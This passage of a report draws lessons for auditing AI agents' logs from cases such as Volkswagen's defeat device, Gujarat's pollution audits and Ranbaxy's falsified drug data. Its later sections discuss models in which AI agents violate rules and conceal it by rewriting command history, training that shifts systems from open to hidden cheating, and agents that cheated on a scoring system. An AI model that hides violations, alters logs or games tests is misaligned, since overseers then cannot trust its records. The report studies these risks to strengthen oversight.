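Outside supervision seems to have helped, though slowly. In a closing letter, the Court Appointed Monitor (2022) judged that the risk of further failures had probably fallen, but still described false maintenance records and repeated attempts to hide violations. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Final Status Report* (2022), prosecutors attributed Carnival's environmental improvements almost entirely to the prosecution and the oversight that followed. They had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the company's conduct in the first two years makes it plausible.

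The monitor learned a great deal from employees who spoke in confidence. They trusted his team partly because the court published his reports, where they could see that he passed on their concerns without naming them. An auditor who sees only an AI provider's files would miss this kind of evidence.

### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

An inspector could have caught Princess's engineers by reading the sounding sheets. Volkswagen's deception was harder to detect from the records, because the emissions data it gave to regulators came from real measurements.

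A carmaker needs a certificate from EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States. The carmaker runs its own tests on the car and submits the results, and EPA repeats some of the tests. During the official test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test. According to the EPA, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When it detected a test, it ran the emissions controls fully. In ordinary driving it weakened them, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs.

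Neither checking Volkswagen's paperwork nor repeating the official test would have revealed this. The car would have passed again even if EPA had tested the same model on its own rollers, with its own instruments and staff. The reference tests of power-plant monitors have a similar weakness when the plant knows the test date in advance.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University instead measured three diesel cars with portable equipment while driving them on ordinary routes in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work and expected to find that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The engineers published the results in May 2014.

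| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in a laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the portable equipment was reading too high, and showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit in most ordinary driving.

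A deployer can come closest to the road test by checking the log of an agent's real work as well as its test tasks. Software that could recognise a test task would have much more trouble telling which ordinary emails the deployer plans to check.

The road measurements showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, tested updated cars in May 2015 and found only a limited improvement. It also departed from the official test by repeating one part of it, and emissions rose as the test went on. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

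Volkswagen admitted the deception to the regulators on 3 September 2015, after they made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. EPA made it public on 18 September, sixteen months after the university published its measurements, in a notice covering about 482,000 cars and citing emissions of up to 40 times the limit. The regulators might have waited longer if they had not been able to keep the new models off the market. A deployer that finds a discrepancy in a provider's log will therefore want similar leverage, such as a right to withhold payment until the provider explains the discrepancy.

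In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. As with Princess, the charges included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents after learning of the investigation. Cases against individuals took much longer. In May 2025, almost ten years after the EPA's notice, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

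## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have an outside environmental audit every year. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor.

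### How factories bought favourable audits

An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The written rules were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. A factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

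Factories and auditors told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300, would buy a report. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A reputation for leniency also helped an auditor win customers.

The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to end the scheme because nobody used the results. In 2010 the court refused and told the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", as Harvard Kennedy School (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

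### Random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
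- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

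To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

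The researchers also used the repeat readings as their measure of true emissions. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took these readings at a sample of plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors. Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, a separate survey collected 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants.

### Readings just below the legal limit

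The clearest evidence of false reporting concerned particles in chimney gases, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while the repeat readings put 59% above it.

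The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the repeat readings did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had cleaned their emissions only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. The repeat readings also included more very low values than the auditors reported. An auditor who wanted to please a clean factory had no reason to raise its figures, so some auditors had probably skipped the measurement and written down a figure that looked safe.

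Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the repeat measurements. Some of that difference may be real, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. Cleaner running would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

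### More accurate reports and less pollution

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but the remaining cluster of particle readings shows that some false reports continued.

The improvement came from a change in how the same firms reported, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the new system. A deployer choosing between auditors of an AI provider might therefore learn more from the terms of the engagement than from the auditor's reputation.

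Between 26% and 36% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new auditing system did not significantly change this. The researchers found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants avoided filing.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research centre the researchers are affiliated with, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

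The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

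The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that auditors and the people checking them might learn to collude over a period longer than two years.

### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts together, so its results can't be attributed to any one part. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. An auditor with higher pay but no checks could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the factory. Checks would be weaker if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

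The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the pay helped, but it started for everyone in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after someone had recently checked their work.

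*Audit the Auditors* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a simple account of why checks might have this effect. Let *β* be the auditor's effort, *P* the chance that the audited firm has a problem, *a* the level of checking, *L* the auditor's loss when a check exposes a missed problem, and *k* the cost of effort. The auditor chooses *β* to minimise

*P*(1 − *β*)*aL* + ½*kβ*²,

which gives *β* = *PaL*/*k*. Twice as much checking therefore produces twice as much effort, as long as *β* stays below its maximum of 1. The formula applies when the auditor knows the level of checking in advance, as Gujarat's auditors did.

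### The repeat measurements that Gujarat dropped

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator then introduced random assignment of auditors and fixed fees. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that repeat measurements on site had not begun by 2019. Officials were reviewing the audit reports instead.

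None of the officials explained the omission to 3ie. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them. But neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on the audits' accuracy since 2015, so the 80% improvement may not apply to the version that Gujarat adopted.

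The reform also spread slowly. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but had not changed their rules by 2019. Neither state had Gujarat's existing network of auditors or its court order.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in its national Environment Audit Rules. The rules also bar auditors from checking a business they have a financial interest in or have sold other services to. But they leave the fees to later guidelines, and they still list audits that a project's owner assigns among the auditors' duties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the allocation of authority and in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

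### How more audits can encourage concealment

The engineering colleges could measure a factory's pollution again because the factory was still running. An agent sends a particular email only once, so anyone who checks later depends on records that somebody may have altered. Gans and Holden (2026) study this problem with a theoretical model in their economics working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*

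In the model, the provider sets the agent's objective, including the penalty for a violation, and decides how often to audit. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting its command history. The agent knows the odds of an audit and picks the option with the best expected result.

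The reasoning can be put in simplified notation. Let *g* be the agent's gain from a violation, *c* the amount of concealment, *k*(*c*) its cost, *q* the chance of an audit, *d*(*c*) the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and *S* the penalty. The expected payoff from a violation is

*g* − *k*(*c*) − *q* × *d*(*c*) × *S*.

More frequent audits make violations less attractive, so some agents stop. They also make concealment more valuable to the agents that continue.

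Suppose that an audit finds an open violation 80% of the time. By paying a cost of 3, the agent can hide the violation well enough to reduce this to 10%. With a penalty of 40, these invented figures give:

| Agent's gain from a violation | 5% of actions audited | 20% of actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Violates openly; 4% chance of detection | Does not violate |
| 10 | Violates openly; 4% chance of detection | Violates and conceals; 2% chance of detection |

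When there are four times as many audits, one agent stops committing violations and the other becomes half as likely to be caught. An auditor who saw only the number of detected violations could easily conclude that both agents had improved.

To deter an agent completely, the chance of an audit must be at least

*q*\* = (1/*S*) × max [(*g* − *k*(*c*)) / *d*(*c*)],

where the maximum is over every level of concealment. For the agent with a gain of 10, open violation gives 10/0.8 = 12.5 and concealment gives 7/0.1 = 70. With a penalty of 40, the provider would have to audit 175% of actions, which is impossible. With a penalty of 2,000, it would need to audit only 3.5%.

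Fines on people can't rise indefinitely, because people have limited wealth and can refuse a job on harsh terms, but a provider can in principle make the penalty in an agent's objective as large as it likes. Gans and Holden therefore find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, but only if evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the provider can set a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

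If the agent in the example could destroy all the evidence while losing only 3, it would keep a gain of 7 regardless of the penalty or the number of audits. The provider would then have to protect the evidence, increase the agent's loss from concealment or reduce the gain from violating. It could reduce the gain by giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

Gans and Holden apply this model to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, and the agents earned nothing by stopping. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, so cheating could not leave them worse off than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. In the model's terms, the penalty was too small, and the agents had time to study a scoring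 system they believed OpenAI had fixed in advance.

The paper is theoretical and contains no experiment on AI agents. A real agent may misjudge the chance of an audit, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action it prefers. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the paper does not test its proposed controls in a working company network.

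*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which developers penalize an AI system in training each time a monitor detects cheating. On tasks the system is not confident of solving, the penalty can shift it from open to concealed cheating if the loss from concealment is smaller than the penalty avoided and concealed cheating yields more reward than honest work. Hochberg finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding an honest report that a task is impossible, does not always have this effect.

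A deployer that audits a provider's logs has less power than the provider in Gans and Holden's model. The deployer does not set the agent's objective, and a contract normally limits the provider's liability, so the deployer cannot rely on rare audits backed by an enormous penalty. If the provider also holds the only evidence, more frequent audits could lead a dishonest provider to hide its omissions better.

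### Who checks AI providers' logging

Business customers commonly rely on a SOC 2 report, a type defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, for assurance about a software provider. The provider chooses and pays the accounting firm, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The provider also writes the system description that the firm examines, decides which products to include, and lists the controls meant to protect them. The report always covers security, but the provider chooses whether to add other subjects, such as the completeness and accuracy of its data processing.

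In a Type 1 report, accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, often by examining samples. For logging, they might confirm that a system was recording events, that few people could delete them and that staff reviewed the alerts. This is useful evidence about the log's integrity, but the standard does not specifically require the accountants to run an agent and check that each of its actions appears in the log. A provider could therefore have a clean report and still have a fault like the one in Microsoft's Copilot, where logging was on but some file accesses were missing from the log.

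AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer. It requires the agent's activity to be logged, and certification involves technical tests of the agent as well as a review of the provider's controls. The tests mainly look for unsafe or unreliable behaviour, so passing them doesn't establish that the log is complete. A tester could check this with little extra work, because it already gives the agent known tasks. The provider still pays for certification, but the company behind the standard also offers insurance for AI agents, which gives it some reason to want accurate results.

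METR, an outside research group, took no fee for its inquiry at OpenAI, although OpenAI set the dates it could examine. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, tested Google's Gemini model with prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google approved the testing code before the encrypted prompts entered its protected hardware, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. Keeping the prompts secret prevented preparation, much as the unannounced visits did in Gujarat. However, AVERI reported to Google in confidence and no safety score was published, so customers learned little about the model's performance. The test also covered the model's answers, not its logs.

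None of these arrangements has all the features of the Gujarat reform. There is some evidence that who pays matters in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Deployers could copy the investors and jointly pay for audits of a provider's logs. They could agree on a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random and set the fee in advance. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's systems, as they probably would with a large AI provider. A second tester could repeat part of the work by running known actions from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results with the auditor's findings.

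Gujarat's regulator could impose such a system because a court had already made audits compulsory. Deployers would need the provider's consent, and a small customer has little chance of getting it alone. Customers with more bargaining power can at least follow the advice in Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) and require access to incident records and an independent review. The contract would also need to say who chooses the reviewer, since even a generous audit clause could leave that choice to the provider.

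## Drug makers' laboratory records: Ranbaxy and the rules on data integrity

In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's figure by returning to the same factory about ten days later. Drug regulators can seldom repeat a company's tests so easily. Before a company can sell a generic drug, a copy of a brand-name medicine, it has to show that patients absorb the copy much as they absorb the original and that the tablets keep their strength until the expiry date. Tests on stored tablets can take a year or more, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews the company's own results. Patients cannot see whether a tablet is too weak.

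The FDA "relies upon manufacturers to comply with federal standards and provide truthful information", a federal prosecutor said in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Ranbaxy, an Indian company, sold medicines in more than 100 countries. The Washington Times (2008) listed it among the world's ten largest generic drug makers.

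### An internal review that compared filings with data

In August 2004 Dinesh Thakur, who compiled data for Ranbaxy's drug applications, had a hastily arranged meeting with his boss, Rajinder Kumar (Eban, 2013, *Dirty medicine*). Kumar showed him a World Health Organization (WHO) report on Vimta Labs, a contract laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine. Many of the patients in Vimta's study did not seem to exist, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), and much of the data on the drug in their blood appeared to be invented. Kumar asked Thakur to find out whether Ranbaxy's other data had similar problems.

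Nobody at Ranbaxy knew in full how the company had won approval for its drugs, according to a book extract in ThePrint. Separate groups developed products for different parts of the world and almost never shared information. Thakur's team went through the filings to check whether the data behind them matched.

Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports that the review found scientists had used cheaper ingredients than they should have, manipulated test settings, and bought brand-name drugs to use in place of Ranbaxy's own to win approval. In late 2004 Kumar told the chief executive and a board committee that the company had falsified data for more than 200 products. Managers did not correct the problems, according to Stein Mitchell, the law firm that represented Thakur. Thakur left in 2005 and went to the authorities.

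Thakur could compare the filings with the data because he worked at Ranbaxy. A regulator sees the filing for its own country and, during an inspection, some of the data behind it. An employee of an AI company could similarly compare its internal records with the logs that customers receive, but a deployer could not.

### Refrigerated tablets and false test dates

A drug's expiry date depends on stability tests. The company keeps tablets in a chamber at a fixed temperature and humidity, takes some out at set intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and measures how far they have deteriorated. In February 2006 FDA investigators visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India. They found hundreds of samples that staff had taken out of the chamber and put in refrigerators. The FDA (2009) told Ranbaxy's chief executive in a letter that the logbooks did not show which samples were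 in the refrigerators, how long they had been there or why.

Ranbaxy counted 239 samples in cold storage for its US applications. It later listed 67, but it had no clear record of how long they had been kept there, so it estimated between 2 and 201 days.

Cold slows the breakdown of most drugs, so if staff take a tablet out of the chamber after six months, refrigerate it, and test it three months later, the result may still be fairly accurate for a six-month-old tablet. But if they took it out after two months, the "six-month" result would make the drug look more stable than it was, and only reliable dates could show which had happened.

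Ranbaxy carried out some tests months later than it reported, and did some tests that should have been months apart on the same day or within a few days. In August 2006 it sent the FDA corrected dates for several drugs, but it kept giving the false dates for at least two of those drugs in its later annual reports.

Ranbaxy and a consultant audited the stability data in its US applications. In applications still awaiting approval, they found 2,257 errors in test dates and another 1,385 entries with errors in the results or corrected limits. They found 1,676 errors in 15 applications that the FDA had already approved. Many of these errors may have concealed nothing. Ranbaxy rechecked 129 of the refrigerated samples and reported that all had met their limits, although all 171 reports on them gave wrong dates. In at least one case, however, the original report listed a batch as passing when it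 contained too much of an impurity.

In 2007, Ranbaxy sent the FDA two conflicting sets of corrected reports for some batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One set showed that samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator, while the other included nothing about refrigeration and sometimes gave different test dates and results. Three people had prepared, checked and approved each set.

In March 2008 FDA investigators found manufacturing records signed or initialled by employees who had not been in the factory on the dates shown. Detecting this required checking the manufacturing records against another source, such as staff attendance records. The Justice Department later said that Ranbaxy had also submitted test data for samples that never existed.

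### Eight years from disclosure to guilty plea

The table combines these accounts with the official actions in FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2004 | Kumar tells board members about the false data |
| 2005 | Thakur leaves Ranbaxy and reports it to the authorities |
| February 2006 | FDA investigators find the refrigerated samples |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter |
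| April 2007 | Thakur files a whistleblower lawsuit |
| September 2008 | The FDA restricts imports from Paonta Sahib |
| February 2009 | The FDA suspends its normal review of applications that use the factory's data |
| January 2012 | The Justice Department files a settlement that would place Ranbaxy under court orders |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty |

The subsidiary admitted seven felonies, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The charges covered substandard manufacturing at two Indian factories, failure to file required reports, and false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about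 $48.6 million as a whistleblower. Ranbaxy pointed out that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated with the investigation.

Ranbaxy had been less cooperative in 2008, when the Justice Department went to court to make it hand over documents. Meanwhile, American health programmes were still buying the drugs. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the civil claims covered purchases up to September 2010, about five years after Thakur went to the authorities. The public learned the details slowly. The FDA's published letter of 2009 blacks out the names of some products, so a doctor could not have used it to identify every affected drug.

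In 2009, the FDA responded to Ranbaxy under its policy on fraud, which allows it to reject an application that contains unreliable data even if the company replaces the data. The company then has to submit a new application, identify what was false in the old one, and have a top executive certify the new one. A deployer could put a similar rule in its contract, so that if a provider knowingly falsified one log entry, the deployer could treat every log from the same harness as unreliable until someone had checked it.

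The 2012 court orders required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to review its applications and an outside auditor for its factories, and to set up a separate office for data reliability. Ranbaxy chose and paid these people itself, much as Gujarat's factories had paid their auditors, but it could be punished for contempt of court if it broke the orders.

### What American rules require of a laboratory's records

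Drug regulators use "data integrity" more broadly than this report uses "integrity". The FDA includes completeness, consistency and accuracy as well as protection from alteration. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes reliable data with the acronym ALCOA. The table compares ALCOA's five principles with the letter to Ranbaxy.

| Principle | Meaning in a laboratory | Failure at Ranbaxy |
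|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work | Signatures of employees who were absent |
| Legible | Other people can read the record | The letter cites none |
| Contemporaneous | Staff record the work as they do it | Test dates that were wrong by months |
| Original | The company keeps the first record or a true copy | 122 cases of values that staff had copied wrongly from the raw data |
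| Accurate | The record matches what happened | A pass for a batch with too much of an impurity |

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires computer records to have an audit trail, which is a log of changes to those records. Under eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, software must record the time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA copy it.

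The regulation requires the audit trail to record these actions "independently", which means only that the operator does not write it. The company still chooses the software, its settings and its administrators. An AI provider has the same control over its harness.

In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce this requirement on its own while it reconsidered Part 11. Older rules on drug manufacturing still applied, and these require "complete data derived from all tests". The 2018 guidance is not binding, but it explains how the FDA reads those rules. Its recommendations include:

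- The person who can alter files and settings should not be responsible for the records' content.
- Staff should not share a login that allows them to change data, because nobody could then tell who made a change.
- Software should save each step as it finishes, rather than waiting for the end of a series.
- Reviewers should read the audit trail along with the results, and before the company releases a batch if the rules require a review of the data then.

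The third recommendation would also suit an AI agent's log. If the harness saves its log only when a session ends, a crash can erase the record of the whole session, and the harness can drop entries before anyone else receives them.

### Six runs and one reported result

In an invented example, a laboratory tests a batch of tablets with a chromatograph, which separates a dissolved tablet into its ingredients and measures each one. The tablets must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose. The analyst tests the batch six times and reports only the last result.

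| File number | Time | Analyst's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 09:00 | Test | 94.1% |
| 412 | 09:30 | Test 2 | 94.6% |
| 413 | 10:00 | Equilibration | 93.9% |
| 414 | 10:30 | Test 3 | Stopped early |
| 415 | 11:00 | Test 4 | 94.4% |
| 416 | 11:30 | Batch 27 | 95.2% |

The report on run 416 is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate about that run, but it is misleading about the batch, because the five completed runs average 94.4%, which is below the limit. ALCOA does not explicitly include completeness, so the FDA adds it in its definition of data integrity. ALCOA+, an extended version, emphasizes completeness more.

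Repeated testing works for a dishonest laboratory because every measurement contains some error. If a substandard batch has a chance *p* of passing each run, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each run has an 8% chance of producing a result the laboratory can report, six runs give it a 39% chance of getting at least one. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. It also objects to laboratories running real samples under labels such as "test" or "equilibration", which are meant for preparing the instrument.

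An honest laboratory may need to disregard a result, for example because an air bubble spoiled the run. The FDA allows this if the laboratory documents a scientific reason and keeps the original result in the records that the company's quality staff review. The laboratory must also explain any run it stopped.

An inspector can look for the other five runs in several places:

| Record | What it would show | If the audit trail was off |
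|---|---|---|
| Raw data files | Four results and one unfinished run missing from the report | The files remain unless someone deletes them, and a deletion would leave no entry |
| File numbers | The report uses 416, but files 411 to 415 have no report | A gap may remain after a deletion if nobody can reset the numbering |
| Audit trail | Who started, stopped, renamed or deleted each run | Nothing |
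| Instrument's usage log | Three hours of use for a half-hour test | The same, if the analyst cannot edit it |
| Weighing records | Six portions of tablet, if the analyst prepared a new one each time | The same |

Suppose the analyst switched off the audit trail and deleted the five files. The usage log would still show that the instrument had been running since 09:00, but not what it had measured. The analyst could claim to have been cleaning or calibrating it. The inspector would have good evidence of unexplained work but could not recover the failed results.

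The FDA can act without recovering the missing records. Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if the company did not follow good manufacturing practice in making it, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. A company can therefore break the law by keeping incomplete records. Like the rule that makes power plants pay for missing readings, this makes the record-keeper bear some of the consequences of a gap.

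The FDA also examines records that companies keep for other reasons, such as shipping documents, if they help reconstruct what happened. Someone falsifying a test may not think to change these. An AI agent's harness could retry a failed step five times and log only the attempt that worked. A detailed bill for model calls might show the extra attempts, much as the usage log would in the laboratory.

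### Europe's revised rules and outside suppliers

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of its drug manufacturing guidelines that covers computer systems, asks companies only to consider an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. The Commission proposed a stricter version in July 2025. According to Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, which reproduces the proposal, audit trails should be on and locked at all times. If one can be switched off, only an administrator with no part in the manufacturing work should be able to do so, and this should itself create an entry. In the example, that entry would at least show the inspector when the gap began and who caused it.

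The draft also requires the audit trail to record the old value, the new value and the reason for a change. Colleagues who did not do the work should review the trail for repeated tests, omissions and errors, and should normally finish before the company releases the batch.

The rules on suppliers are especially relevant to AI. A drug company would remain fully responsible for a system that an outside firm ran for it. Depending on the risk, it would have to audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. Its contract would have to cover:

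- reports of incidents, and the conditions for audits
- help from the supplier during a regulator's inspection
- the company's ability to test new versions before release
- control of the data after the contract ends

Deployers in other industries could use this as a checklist. The right to test new versions would be useful when deploying agents, because Dai and colleagues found that the same harness lost far more entries with some models than with others.

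The draft's main requirement for audit trails applies to "manual user interactions", so it may not cover actions that an agent takes on its own. Part 11 has a similar limitation because it refers to operators' actions. Europe is drafting a separate Annex 22 for AI. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft as of 4 November 2026 and would keep large language models out of work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

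Annex 11 is not final either. By April 2026 its drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail, according to a report from an industry conference in *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission.

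### Contract laboratories that swapped or invented samples

Drug companies often hire outside laboratories to test whether people absorb a generic drug the same way as the original. Volunteers take both versions, and the laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the following hours. This leaves the regulator even further from the testing, because the drug company itself may know only what the laboratory reported.

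The WHO inspected the laboratory Vimta on behalf of South Africa's government, which was buying Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. The records of a study with invented patients can look orderly, so an inspector has to look for evidence that the patients existed, such as consent forms or clinic records. In August 2004 the WHO removed three Ranbaxy medicines from its list of approved AIDS drugs because of Vimta's work.

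At Semler Research, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, blood samples did not always match their records. In October 2015, FDA inspectors found a spreadsheet on the company's server detailing how staff had manipulated samples, including by swapping and diluting them. In April 2016, the FDA told drug companies that they had to have Semler's studies repeated at other laboratories. The WHO and the European Medicines Agency also acted against the studies.

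If staff put the wrong blood sample into the instrument, it still measures that sample correctly, as the meter on the *Caribbean Princess* correctly measured seawater. The instrument's audit trail could be complete and unaltered. The inspectors learned about the fraud from a working file outside the official study record. They might never have seen that file if they had asked only for the signed study reports.

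In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices, after finding falsified or otherwise invalid data.

### Tablets kept for later analysis

In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some American generic drug makers had cheated on the absorption tests. At least one, Vitarine, had submitted a brand-name drug for testing as its own, so the test compared the brand-name drug with itself and showed a match. Every reading could have been accurate, so an audit of the laboratory's data might not have revealed the switch.

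The FDA responded with a rule on reserve samples. The laboratory that runs the study must keep samples of both products, usually for at least five years, with enough of each to repeat the required analyses several times. The FDA wants the laboratory to pick these samples at random from the supplies it receives, and not to return them to the drug company. If regulators become suspicious, they can test whether the supposed generic has the ingredients the company listed.

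The rule makes this kind of substitution riskier but has not ended it, since Thakur's review found that Ranbaxy had used brand-name drugs in the same way. The rule also depends on the laboratory being honest. Testing a reserve tablet cannot show that somebody swapped the volunteers' blood samples, and a laboratory that conspired with the drug company could swap the reserve tablets too.

Europe also requires stored samples of finished medicines. Reference samples are for analysis, and retention samples are for identifying a product and its packaging. GMP Publishing's *EU: GMP Annex 19 Updated* reports that the revised rules accept a photograph as a retention sample when keeping a physical one is not reasonably feasible. A photograph can show the label on a box but can't be used to measure the dose.

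For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a reserve sample is the work itself. A deployer can keep each email as delivered and a copy of every file from before and after the agent changed it. Someone could then check what the agent produced even if its log was false. Running the agent again on the same request would be weaker evidence, because a model may act differently the second time.

### Few inspectors and weeks of warning

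Many of these checks depend on someone visiting the factory or laboratory. At Paonta Sahib, FDA investigators found the samples by looking in the refrigerators. The logbooks did not list the samples, so the investigators would have missed them if they had reviewed only the logbooks.

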